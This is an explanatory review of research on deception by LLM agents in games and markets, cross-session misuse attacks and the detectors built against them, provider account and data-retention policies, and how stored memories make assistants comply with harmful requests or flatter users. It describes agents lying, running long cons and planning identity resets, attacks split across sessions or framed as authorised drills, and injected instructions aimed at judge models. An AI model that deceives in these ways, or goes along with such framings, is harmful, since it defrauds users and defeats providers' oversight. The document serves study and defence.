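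A smaller comparison suggests that more capable deceivers would exploit trust more. When Ellawela let the model reason for longer, evil players ran a small version of a long con in nine of 12 games, letting early missions succeed to build trust before a later sabotage. At the lowest reasoning setting, they did this in 36% of five-player games.

### A record of broken promises

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested a more explicit reputation system. Twenty agents running gpt-5-mini each managed industry and military forces, and all depended on a shared natural resource. If it ran out, everyone lost. Each agent could attack its neighbours and told them beforehand whom it would attack, if anyone. In some runs, the software showed agents how well each neighbour's earlier declarations had matched its actions.

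Agents lied in 44% of declarations when their instructions said nothing about lying, and in 65% when the instructions allowed it. Showing them each other's records left the overall rate about the same. It did reduce backstabbing (promising peace and then attacking), but that made up only 0.4% to 2% of declarations. Most lies were empty threats or announcements of the wrong target.

Groups with access to the records still did better. Agent survival rose from 26% to 32% in runs without permission to lie, and from 40% to 47% in runs with it. The shared resource collapsed in 13% of runs without the records and in none with them, while the number of attacks hardly changed.

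As in Avalon, the software handled identity, accuracy and recognition, so the experiment tested only how agents responded. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that reputation made lies less effective. They may be right, but they counted the lies agents told without measuring how many their neighbours believed. Better survival could also have come from agents avoiding attacks on neighbours with good records, or managing the resource more carefully. The researchers had also falsely told the agents that they could restore the resource.

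### When notes are not enough

Accurate notes about who broke a promise can also fail to protect the agent that wrote them. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, agents planned privately, announced what they would do, and then acted. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done, gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, and wrote a short assessment to use in the next round.

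The clearest failure came in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while the cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. Even so, any single diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the difference. A diner who orders the cheap dish while the other four order the expensive one loses $1.80.

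When one agent running Llama-4-Maverick dined with four running Claude Opus 4.6, it earned an average of $0.02 a round, while they each averaged $2.62. With four agents running GPT-5.2, it averaged $0.82 and they averaged $2.37. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. The gap persisted through all ten rounds. Llama would have guaranteed itself at least $2 by always ordering the expensive dish.

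Having more information made Llama do worse. When it spoke last, after hearing everyone else's announcements, its average fell to $0.23 with GPT and to a loss of $0.10 with Claude. The pattern didn't always hold, since two Llama agents in a group with three GPT agents earned more than the GPT agents did.

The experimenters' prompts suggest one reason the notes didn't help. An agent saw its trust scores when it made its private plan, but not when it made its final choice. At that point it saw only the new announcements and its own plan, so it could still recognize the other agents, but their past conduct had no direct consequence. Shi and colleagues didn't run a version without notes, so Llama might have done even worse without them.

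### Too much history

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how many past rounds AI agents could see, from none to 80, in four games of cooperation. Seven models played against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 47% of the time with no history, 92% when it saw the last two rounds, and 21% when it saw the last 80.

The rise from none to two fits Axelrod's theory, because an agent can't respond to a move it can't see. Cooperation then declined as the history grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to lasting grievances, since one defection provokes another and both stay in view for many rounds.

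This experiment clearly shows that agents respond to a record, but it doesn't test resistance to cons, because none of the agents was a con artist. An agent that stops cooperating after an old slight would be well protected from a cheat, but it would also stop dealing with an honest plumber who was late once. When Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw 80 rounds with one that saw only two, the agent with the longer memory was less cooperative, by 28 percentage points in one model.

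The content of the memory mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in view but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of cooperation, the agents became much more cooperative. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) compared the same agents with and without researcher-written memories of earlier attempts to misuse them. New attempts were less likely to succeed when the agents remembered earlier ones failing, and more likely when they remembered earlier ones succeeding.

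Memory can make an unnoticed con more harmful. An assistant that pays a fake invoice will probably remember the payment as a routine one to a familiar supplier, which makes the next fake invoice look more normal.

### Customers who don't punish, and sellers who come back

In a market, customers can punish a cheat by going elsewhere. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated experts who, like plumbers, know better than their customers what the customers need. Even when the agents dealt with each other repeatedly, so that customers could learn from experience, the experts often committed fraud and got away with it. The customers chose mainly by price and didn't punish dishonesty enough to discourage it.

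Models seem to have more trouble using reputation among strangers than direct experience. *CoopEval* (2026), which compares ways of sustaining cooperation between language models, found reputation significantly less effective than repeated play with the same partner. In at least some settings, models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. This reverses the dues that Friedman and Resnick described. If newcomers get better treatment than partners with a good record, agents have no reason to build one or to keep an old name.

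*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied the sellers' side of this problem in a market where GPT-4o agents traded goods whose quality only the seller knew. Buyers' ratings built up into a public score, and both sides remembered earlier rounds. An honest sale of a good product earned the seller $4, while passing off a poor product as a good one earned $6 and cost the buyer $4. With ratings alone, the market still averaged 45.8 counterfeit sales per run, about 13% of all sales.

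The researchers also asked the sellers about their intentions before they acted. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. The theory predicts both weaknesses, because ratings deter cheating only when sellers keep a stable identity and have a future worth protecting. The experiment had no version without ratings, so it can't show how much cheating the ratings prevented.

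A second version of the market added a warrant. Sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, and a buyer who found the claim false could pay $1 to challenge it and collect the deposit. A successful challenge turned the cheat's $6 profit into a $2 loss. Counterfeit sales fell to 14 per run, or 3% of the total. Of the market studies here, this one has the clearest evidence of a drop in successful deception, and the improvement came from a penalty that doesn't depend on memory. The deposit is at stake in a single sale, so a seller can't escape the loss by changing names afterwards. When the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war, however, counterfeit sales were almost as common with the warrant as without it.

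*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) complicates the theory of cheap pseudonyms. In its economic model, a good reputation brings a seller more business, which gives the seller more to lose by cheating but also more to steal.

Someone who changes names to deceive an assistant avoids most of the disadvantages that a newcomer faces in a market, because a new user can usually expect full service from the first message. For the user with 34 accounts, then, the main obstacle to getting a clean record is the trouble of signing up, plus any checks the provider makes.

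## Can a provider's records catch misuse spread over many conversations?

A provider can check a user's account record as well as the current conversation. It has good reason to, because a check limited to one message or session will miss any purpose that shows up only across several.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets and asks separate questions about ticket security features, home printing and resale sites. Suppose 1,000 people ask the question about security features in the same words, and one of them is a forger. A check based only on that question, however sophisticated, must either refuse 999 honest people or help the forger. If the provider's records also showed that six of the 1,000 had asked about printing and resale, the check could single out those six, although five of them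 would still be innocent.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this blind spot matters. They tried to get harmful material out of nine models in 1,080 runs, and counted a run as a success if it produced at least half of what the harmful project needed. Runs succeeded 18.7% of the time when everything was in one prompt, 26% when spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when spread over separate sessions. The effect varied between models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were not noticeably easier to exploit across sessions.

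Real attackers have used the same weakness. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which spies convinced an AI agent over many sessions that it was doing authorised security testing. The agent carried out roughly 80% to 90% of the intrusion, and each step looked harmless by itself.

### Finding the related questions

Liao and colleagues built a detector that looks for past questions that may share a purpose with the new one. The provider keeps a bank of earlier questions. When a new question q arrives, the software retrieves the K questions whose embeddings are closest to it. A language model then reads them together, guesses what task they might belong to, and labels that task harmful or benign:

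verdict = J(q, q₁, …, q_K)

J is the judge, and q₁ to q_K are the retrieved questions.

Ordinary embeddings are poorly suited to linking questions from the same task, because they would place a question about ticket holograms far from one about printers. Liao and colleagues therefore retrained a small embedding model on pairs of such questions so that it would place them close together even when their wording had little in common. The retrained model found more of the related questions than models with over 25 times as many parameters.

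They tested the detector on 2,005 questions from 334 tasks, half of which were harmful, after another model had reworded each question. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the judge, recall (the share of harmful cases caught) was 52% when the judge was given one related question, 66% with three and 74% with five. With five, the judge also wrongly flagged 78 of the 903 questions from benign tasks, or 8.6%.

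Better retrieval would not have raised recall much further. When Liao and colleagues gave the same judge five questions that all came from the same task, it still caught only 77% of the harmful questions. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, cut false alarms to 3.5% but caught only 59%. The researchers also helped the judges by telling them that the questions came from one larger task, which a provider couldn't do.

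A real provider would have to find the related questions among a huge number of others. When Liao and colleagues mixed their test questions into 50,000 that people had really asked ChatGPT, the closest match came from the right task 96% of the time. That was fairly easy because most of the 50,000 were about something else. When they added five easily confused questions for each test question, the figure fell to 77%. With 24 competing tasks added as well, the closest match for a harmful question was right only 51% to 62% of the time, depending on the embedding model, compared with 88% to 96% for a benign one. They chose the confusing questions with their own embedding model, which probably made the test harder for it than for the other models.

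The provider also has to decide whose questions to search. If it searches only the user's own account, the forger can ask about holograms from one account and printers from another. If it searches everyone's, it can connect the two accounts, but it might also connect a stranger's question about printers to a fan's question about holograms. Liao and colleagues warn that the method could block innocent people by combining unrelated questions into an apparent crime. They recommend using it to choose which cases to examine more closely, not as a complete defence.

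### Reading the whole log

Since current models can read very long texts, a provider could skip retrieval and give the judge everything. Azarafrooz, of the company Intrinsec AI, compared this with two alternatives in a benchmark called CSTM-Bench. It has two sets of 54 invented scenarios each. Every scenario has an AI agent in a role such as customer support, and a log of the messages it received over about 20 to 40 sessions. In each set, 26 scenarios contain an attack, 14 contain routine work, and 14 contain innocent work that looks suspicious, such as a long run of approvals followed by one more request.

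Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every scenario in three ways: reading each session separately, reading the whole log at once, and reading only the 50 fragments that another program had ranked as most surprising.

| What the judge read | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, harder set | False alarms on suspicious-looking innocent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
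| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

In the first set, every attack contained at least one session that looked bad by itself. To make the harder set, Azarafrooz had another Claude model reword each of those sessions until it got past the single-session judge or six attempts had failed. The reworded sessions kept concrete details such as file names and web addresses, but often presented the work as an approved test or exercise. The judge tended to pass sessions framed this way.

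After the rewording, the single-session judge missed 12 attacks, which are the best test of whether reading the whole log helps. A judge that read the whole log caught five of them. But it missed six attacks that the single-session judge still caught, apparently because it overlooked a few bad sessions among many ordinary ones. Even the longest log took up less than 15% of the model's capacity, so the logs were not too long to read.

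The 50 fragments held up better, mainly because selecting them kept obvious evidence from getting lost. Going by Azarafrooz's lists of missed attacks, this method caught 13 of the 14 attacks that a single session could still reveal, and six of the 12 in which every session looked innocent. In the second group, it caught only one more than the full log did.

These numbers are small. On the harder set, the fragments caught seven attacks that the full log missed, and missed one that the full log caught. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz, the sole author, designed both the test and the selection method that did best on it, and used only Claude models. He advises treating every figure as directional.

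A model that judges whether users' messages are deceptive can itself be deceived by them. CSTM-Bench includes messages that look harmless separately but form an instruction to the judge when the software joins them into one log. In other scenarios, the attacker finishes the attack, then adds a session claiming it was an authorised drill and asking the judge to withdraw the alert. The judge can't verify that claim, so Azarafrooz counts withdrawing the alert as a missed attack. Selecting fragments may break up an instruction that spans many messages, but a single message to the judge could be surprising enough to be selected.

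### Counting what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman try to avoid this problem by ignoring what users say about themselves. Their detector, Magnet, keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained. Experts first list the capabilities that a particular kind of attack requires. After each session, a model reads only the assistant's output and marks each capability with a 1 if the session supplied it and a 0 if it didn't. The software then combines the sessions with a logical "or", so a capability counts as obtained if any session supplied it. For an attack that requires four capabilities, three sessions might give

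(0, 1, 0, 0) ∨ (0, 0, 0, 0) ∨ (0, 1, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 0, 1)

This user has two of the four capabilities. The provider decides what fraction should trigger a flag, and a reviewer can see which capabilities led to it.

Innocent sessions don't add to the inventory or dilute it, and repeating a session doesn't change it. A good excuse doesn't help the user once the assistant has supplied the capability. The reworded sessions that fooled the judges in CSTM-Bench might therefore have less effect on Magnet, though Isak and Dressman didn't test Magnet on those sessions.

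Magnet's developers tested it on 336 scenarios, and the published percentages fit an even split between 168 attacks and 168 innocent cases. On that basis, Magnet caught 126 attacks (75%) and raised six false alarms. Checking each session separately caught 75 attacks (45%) with three false alarms. A third detector, modelled on Azarafrooz's, read the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and caught 121 attacks with seven false alarms. Looking across sessions clearly helped, but Magnet caught only five more attacks than the simpler 20-message method.

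Magnet did hold up better when an attacker flooded the record. Isak and Dressman repeated the messages from one attack session up to 25 times so that the copies would crowd other evidence out of the 20 places. The simpler detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. At some intermediate levels of repetition, the simpler detector did as well as Magnet or better, so its weakness was clear only under heavy flooding.

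Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have listed, and Isak and Dressman tried just two, phishing and making incendiary devices. They also assumed that each attacker used one account. Because the inventory never shrinks, an honest user may eventually fill it. For example, a freelance web developer builds login pages and writes code that sends emails, and both are on Magnet's list for phishing. The innocent half of the test came from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, which gives little idea of how a developer's account would look after two years.

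### What happens to a flagged account

A detector's false alarms matter more in real use than in a balanced test, because most users are honest. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to someone assembling an attack, and Magnet performs as it did in the test. Among a million accounts, it would flag 750 of the 1,000 attackers and about 36,000 innocent users, so only 2% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. To raise that share to half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 28 innocent accounts to about one in 1,300. The real rate might be much lower than in the test, since few people's ordinary chats resemble a failed attack. But a provider that automatically banned every flagged account would still risk punishing far more honest users than attackers.

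According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations that show signs of misuse, and trained reviewers then consider each one along with any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. When conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

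These measures stop people from escaping their record by changing names, but only if the company can tell which accounts belong to the same person. OpenAI doesn't publish how often it succeeds at this. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through things that are harder for an attacker to replace than a user name or email address, such as payment methods, devices and internet addresses. Each of these can also wrongly link different people. Family members may share a computer and a credit card, and a whole office may share an internet address.

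Many people reach OpenAI's models through another company's app, so OpenAI may know them only by a code that the app's developer supplies, called a safety identifier. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company blocks that identifier from its models after a high-confidence violation. It asks developers to make sure blocked users can't open another account, and warns that a developer's whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations, which gives developers a reason to police their users. The policy can also be harsh on someone blocked by mistake, because OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

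Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 (January edition) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July edition), nearly eight times as many. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals.

It is hard to tell from these figures how well the bans work. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy and signing up from an unsupported country among the reasons for a ban, and the totals don't separate the two. One person who keeps returning under new names could also account for many of the bans. The appeals don't show the rate of wrongful bans either. There was roughly one appeal for every 29 bans, and some people who never appealed may have been innocent users who gave up or moved to a competitor.

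Providers can also restrict their riskiest models to people they have already checked. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to the public. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, when the two launched in June 2026, Mythos was available only to partners in Anthropic's security programme, the US government and approved biology researchers, with wider trusted-access programmes to follow. A researcher who misuses Mythos could lose that approval and couldn't regain it by signing up with a new email address. However, someone could still steal an approved user's login and benefit from that user's good reputation until the account's activity revealed the misuse.

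### Who keeps the log

Every detector that works across sessions needs the provider or another party to store information about earlier sessions. Businesses that handle medical records or legal advice may find this unacceptable. Some buy access under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request.

From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required these customers to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted to use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One of its examples is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work, the tactic behind the retry arithmetic. The company says its staff can't read the stored conversations by default.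 A small group of approved reviewers can read them when automated systems flag something, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Ordinary consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

OpenAI announced a different approach on August 19, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, in which the customer stores the conversations or holds the only keys that can decrypt them. Software checks related interactions together. If it finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the misuse, but its staff don't see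 the conversation. They can still act on that information, and a customer who appeals can choose to share the evidence.

Anthropic followed in September with its own system. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that effective detection requires storing data long enough to compare it across time and accounts, but that customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software searches the data for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic's *Covered models* says that the system was to arrive in phases from autumn 2026, and that eligible customers could use the Fable models without data retention in the meantime.

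Both designs protect confidential text from the provider's staff, and both make some investigations harder. Under Anthropic's design, a bank would learn that one of its employees was misusing Claude, or that a thief had an employee's login. If the bank's managers were behind the misuse, the warning would go to them. Under OpenAI's, the provider gets a signal too, but its reviewers can't read the conversation to check whether the software made a mistake. That is an important loss if most flags are false alarms.

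According to its developer documentation, OpenAI normally stores abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and longer when this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Some customers have zero retention, but OpenAI can withdraw it from a specific customer for particular models to investigate or prevent a severe risk, after notifying the customer in writing. Its staff may then read content that the software has flagged.

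A 30-day limit reduces the harm from a leak or a nosy employee, but it also helps a patient attacker avoid detection. Someone who asks one question every five weeks may never have two of them in the log at once. A provider could keep something like Magnet's list of ones and zeros for longer and delete the conversations behind it. The list would reveal much less about a user's life than full transcripts do. However, if it wrongly marked a user as having obtained part of a weapon, neither the user nor a reviewer could check the mark against the original conversation.

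### Passing a warning to the assistant

Providers use most of these records to make decisions about accounts and don't pass the information to the assistant. OpenAI has begun to pass some of it on. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in later ones. A model trained for safety work writes them. The company says it keeps them for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and does not treat them as part of ChatGPT's general memory.

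A safety summary can make ChatGPT more careful with a request that would otherwise look ordinary. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% when the danger was to other people and by 39% when it involved suicide or self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so it is unclear how many dangerous cases the model still mishandled. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries.

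The summaries work more like a reputation than a ban does, because they let the assistant become warier without cutting the user off. So far they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. As with other records, keeping them accurate is a problem. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct the summaries about them.

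## Can a user's own history make an assistant too trusting?

A safety summary makes ChatGPT warier of a user whose earlier conversations contained warning signs. But most of what assistants remember is what users have said about themselves, such as their jobs, hobbies, worries and opinions, and this can make an assistant less wary. It can happen without anyone breaking into the memory, even if the user has always told the truth.

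### How background changes a request

Suppose a user asks how to open a certain kind of lock without the key. An assistant with no memory has only the question, and may refuse or answer in general terms. If the user said three weeks ago that they run a locksmith's business, an assistant with memory will probably retrieve that, because it is also about locks. The model then reads the memory alongside the question, assumes the user needs to open the lock for a job, and gives a fuller answer.

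*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes "intent legitimation", in which a model treats a harmful request as justified because stored personal history seems to explain it. In the paper's example, memories of hiking lead an assistant to treat a dangerous request about fire as a question about campfires. This happens without any software malfunction, because retrieval by similarity selects memories on the same subject as the request, which are also the ones most likely to suggest an innocent reason for it.

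Sometimes the assistant is right to relax. Say that 1,000 users ask about the lock, of whom 100 are burglars, and that 300 of the 900 honest users have a memory about working with locks. If only three burglars have one, then burglars make up 1% of the users with such a memory, compared with 10% of everyone who asked. But if 60 burglars have taken the trouble to mention a locksmith's business beforehand, they make up 60 of 360, or 17%. What matters is the ratio

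P(memory | burglar) / P(memory | honest user)

The memory is a reason to trust the user when the ratio is below 1 and a reason for suspicion when it is above 1. The saved sentence is the same in both cases, so the assistant cannot tell from it alone which case applies. For some requests the ratio shouldn't matter, because the assistant should refuse them whoever is asking.

Memory helps protect people from cons, but it can make an assistant easier to con. A customer remembers what the plumber did, whereas an assistant mostly remembers how users describe themselves. It may refuse a suspicious request from a stranger but help someone whose past month of conversation makes the same request seem legitimate. A long con on a person usually requires some honest dealing, but a user can gain an assistant's trust just by talking.

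### Harmless memories, harmful requests

Guo and colleagues measured the effect with a benchmark called PS-Bench. They took ten characters from a collection of long, invented conversations about everyday matters such as hobbies and work, and ran the conversations through five memory systems. They then compared how assistants responded to 750 harmful requests when given three retrieved memories and when given none. The requests came mostly from existing safety tests and covered eight subjects, including financial crime, self-harm and hate speech. An automatic judge counted a reply as harmful if it accepted the request and gave details that could help someone do harm. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 96% of 160 sampled replies.

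| Model | Harmful replies without memory | Harmful replies with memory (range across five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

All 25 combinations of model and memory system gave harmful replies more often than the same model without memory, with relative increases of 16% to 244%. Mem0, which keeps fairly abstract notes, had the lowest rate of the five memory systems with four of the five models. Not every harmful reply was dangerous, since the requests included why the president is so stupid and whether the user should sell sex.

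To find out which memories lead to more harmful replies, Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations to some of the histories, each set on a single theme of irritability, depression, disease, money trouble or loneliness. With GPT-4o and a memory system called LDAgent, harmful replies increased mainly when the theme was related to the request, such as money trouble and a request about financial crime. For other requests, the rate stayed about the same or fell.

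Intent legitimation predicts this, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the main test, the same model and memory system gave more harmful replies on all eight subjects, even though the histories were about ordinary life. A matching theme probably strengthens the effect without being necessary for it. Personal details on any subject may also make a model more talkative and eager to help.

The wording of the request matters too. Guo and colleagues generated 1,986 harmful requests that referred to details of the characters' lives. Without memory, Qwen3-235B complied with these about as often as with the ordinary requests, but with memory it complied much more often. The increase was largest for Deborah, who had lost relatives and close friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and small for Evan, who mostly talked about his routine. Two invented characters are too few to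 establish a pattern, but a real person in Deborah's position might have more to lose from a harmful answer.

Guo and colleagues also examined the internal numbers that Qwen3-8B computes as it processes a request. Harmful and harmless requests produce different patterns, and adding memories moved the pattern for harmful requests closer to the one for harmless requests. The memories may have made the requests register as less harmful, but adding any harmless text might cause a similar shift.

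As a remedy, the researchers had a model pick out memories that might excuse the request and add a reminder not to use them that way. With GPT-4o-mini and the memory system MemOS, harmful replies fell from 28.7% to 19.6%. That is below the 23.1% without any memory, so the reminder must have done more than cancel the effect of the memories, probably by making the model more careful in general. With another system, A-Mem, the reminder also lowered the assistant's score on ordinary questions about past conversations by almost a fifth.

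### Histories built to mislead

A dishonest user could plant memories to get a particular request through, which nobody did in PS-Bench. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates this attack from cases in which an honest user's true memories influence tasks where they don't belong. In the attack, the user mentions an invented role or project in ordinary conversation and later makes a harmful request that seems to be part of it. The user doesn't need access to the model's instructions or the memory files.

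Memory can harm even honest users. An agent that remembers a user is impatient in everyday life may turn off the safety checks in a task at work. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on 105 tasks in which personal traits like this should not have affected the agents' settings. Averaged over six models, agents chose unsuitable settings 39% of the time without memory and 61% to 76% of the time with it.

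Zhang and colleagues report that 3.9% of the dishonest user's harmful requests succeeded without memory and 18.2% to 24.6% succeeded with it. Averaging their results for the individual models gives slightly different figures, 3.1% without memory and 19% to 23% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 refused every request when they had no memory. With memory, Claude complied with 17.5% to 22% of them, depending on the memory system, and GPT-5.1 with 11% to 14%.

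These numbers don't measure how much a dishonest user gains by planning ahead. Zhang and colleagues used PS-Bench's 750 requests and general method, but they didn't compare invented histories with honest ones on the same requests.

Both teams found that memory makes things worse, but the size of its effect is also uncertain. For GPT-4o-mini, the two papers report the same rates with memory, to the first decimal place, for all three memory systems that both tested. But Guo and colleagues put the rate without memory at 23.1%, and Zhang and colleagues put it at 2.5%. The teams' use of different judges doesn't easily explain this gap, because a different judge should have changed the rates with memory as well. Memory therefore adds between 4 and 27 percentage points for this model, depending on which baseline is right.

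Zhang and colleagues' remedy, MemGate, is a small neural network that sits between the memory search and the model. It takes the request's embedding, q, and a memory's embedding, m, and produces a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called g, one for each number in m. The software then ranks the memories by

cos(q, g ⊙ m)

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. If every entry in g is 1, this is the ordinary ranking by similarity. If MemGate shrinks the entries that made an unsuitable memory look relevant, that memory drops down the ranking and the model may never see it. The network learned to do this from 1,640 invented examples, each of which paired a request with one suitable memory and one unsuitable one.

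When OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, ran on GPT-4o-mini, MemGate cut the success rate of harmful requests from 16.8% to 4.4%. The agent's score on ordinary questions about past conversations rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8, and the typical memory search slowed from 1.47 to 1.59 seconds. MemGate helped less on the 105 work tasks, where unsuitable settings fell from 63% to 54%.

However, MemGate can't detect lies. Its only inputs are the embeddings of the request and the memory, so it treats "The user is a locksmith" the same way whether or not it is true. If it hides the burglar's invented business, it will also hide the real locksmith's. This does no harm when the assistant should refuse everyone, but on borderline requests, honest professionals would lose the benefit of their true history. A test of ordinary questions about the past wouldn't reveal that loss.

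### Agreeing with what it remembers

Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A record of the user's beliefs gives them more to agree with. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with the same lead author as *Hidden in Memory*, gave 18 models an invented user's memories and a question that called for an objective answer. The median failure rate was 97%, meaning that the typical model let the user's beliefs distort its answer in nearly every case.

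The figure is correct but easy to misread. Each model answered every question three times, and one bad answer out of three counted as a failure. The median failure rate for a single answer was about 87%. The researchers had also searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the ones that caused failures in several models. The result shows how models handle very hard cases, but is weak evidence of how often they flatter users in daily life.

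When Pulipaka and colleagues removed the memories, five of the models still failed about 30% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues ran the same 200 cases through memory systems that retrieve only some of the memories, and found average failure rates of 19% without memory and roughly 40% to 45% with it. Models also differ a great deal. GPT-5.2, the best in *PersistBench*, failed 36% of the time on a single answer, while Grok 4 failed 99%.

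For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students talk to a chatbot for two weeks, making 90 queries each on average. They then asked several models for advice about ten personal conflicts, taken from online posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time. Adding a student's full conversations raised this by 12 percentage points, but adding a short memory profile based on them raised it by 45. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 2 and 33 points. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain some of their larger effect.

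What a memory system leaves out may explain more of an assistant's misplaced trust. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who expressed a mistaken belief to an assistant, then tested models on a question to which that belief gave the wrong answer. It measured how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no history. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it saw the full earlier conversation and 41.2% of the time when it saw Mem0's notes on it. On science and medical questions, the rate stayed below 4% with every memory system.

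Mem0 saves mainly what the user said, so its notes often recorded the mistake without the assistant's correction. Later answers switched at nearly the same rate whether the assistant had supported the belief (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% if the user admitted the mistake. It also fell when Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation, from 41% to 12.8%.

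A failed con could leave the same kind of record. Suppose a user claims to be a nurse and the assistant explains why it doubts this. A memory system that saves mainly the user's statements may keep the claim but not the assistant's doubts, so the failed lie could help the user in a later conversation. This is a prediction from Bensal and colleagues' results, since they studied mistaken beliefs rather than cons. But a liar is unlikely to make the admission that worked so well in their test.

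### History as a reason for caution

The same knowledge of a user can make an assistant safer. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a reply as unsafe for a specific user when it would be harmless to most people but puts that user at risk. Advice to try a crash diet, for example, could be dangerous for someone who told the assistant about an eating disorder in an earlier conversation. An assistant without memory would miss the danger unless the user mentioned the disorder again. *PSG-Agent* (2025) likewise treats the right decision about a request as one that can depend on the user's profile.

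The clearest evidence that history improves a safety response is that ChatGPT gave safe replies more often when OpenAI supplied it with safety summaries. Earlier context also helped within one long conversation, where safe replies rose by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI had also trained the model to use such context more carefully, so the results don't separate the effect of memory from that of training. They also come from OpenAI's tests of its own product.

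*Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 gave safer replies on average when it was given any description of the user's identity, though the improvement varied between identities. A bare label such as "man" doesn't explain why someone would want help with a crime, which may be why it didn't have the effect that richer histories had in PS-Bench.

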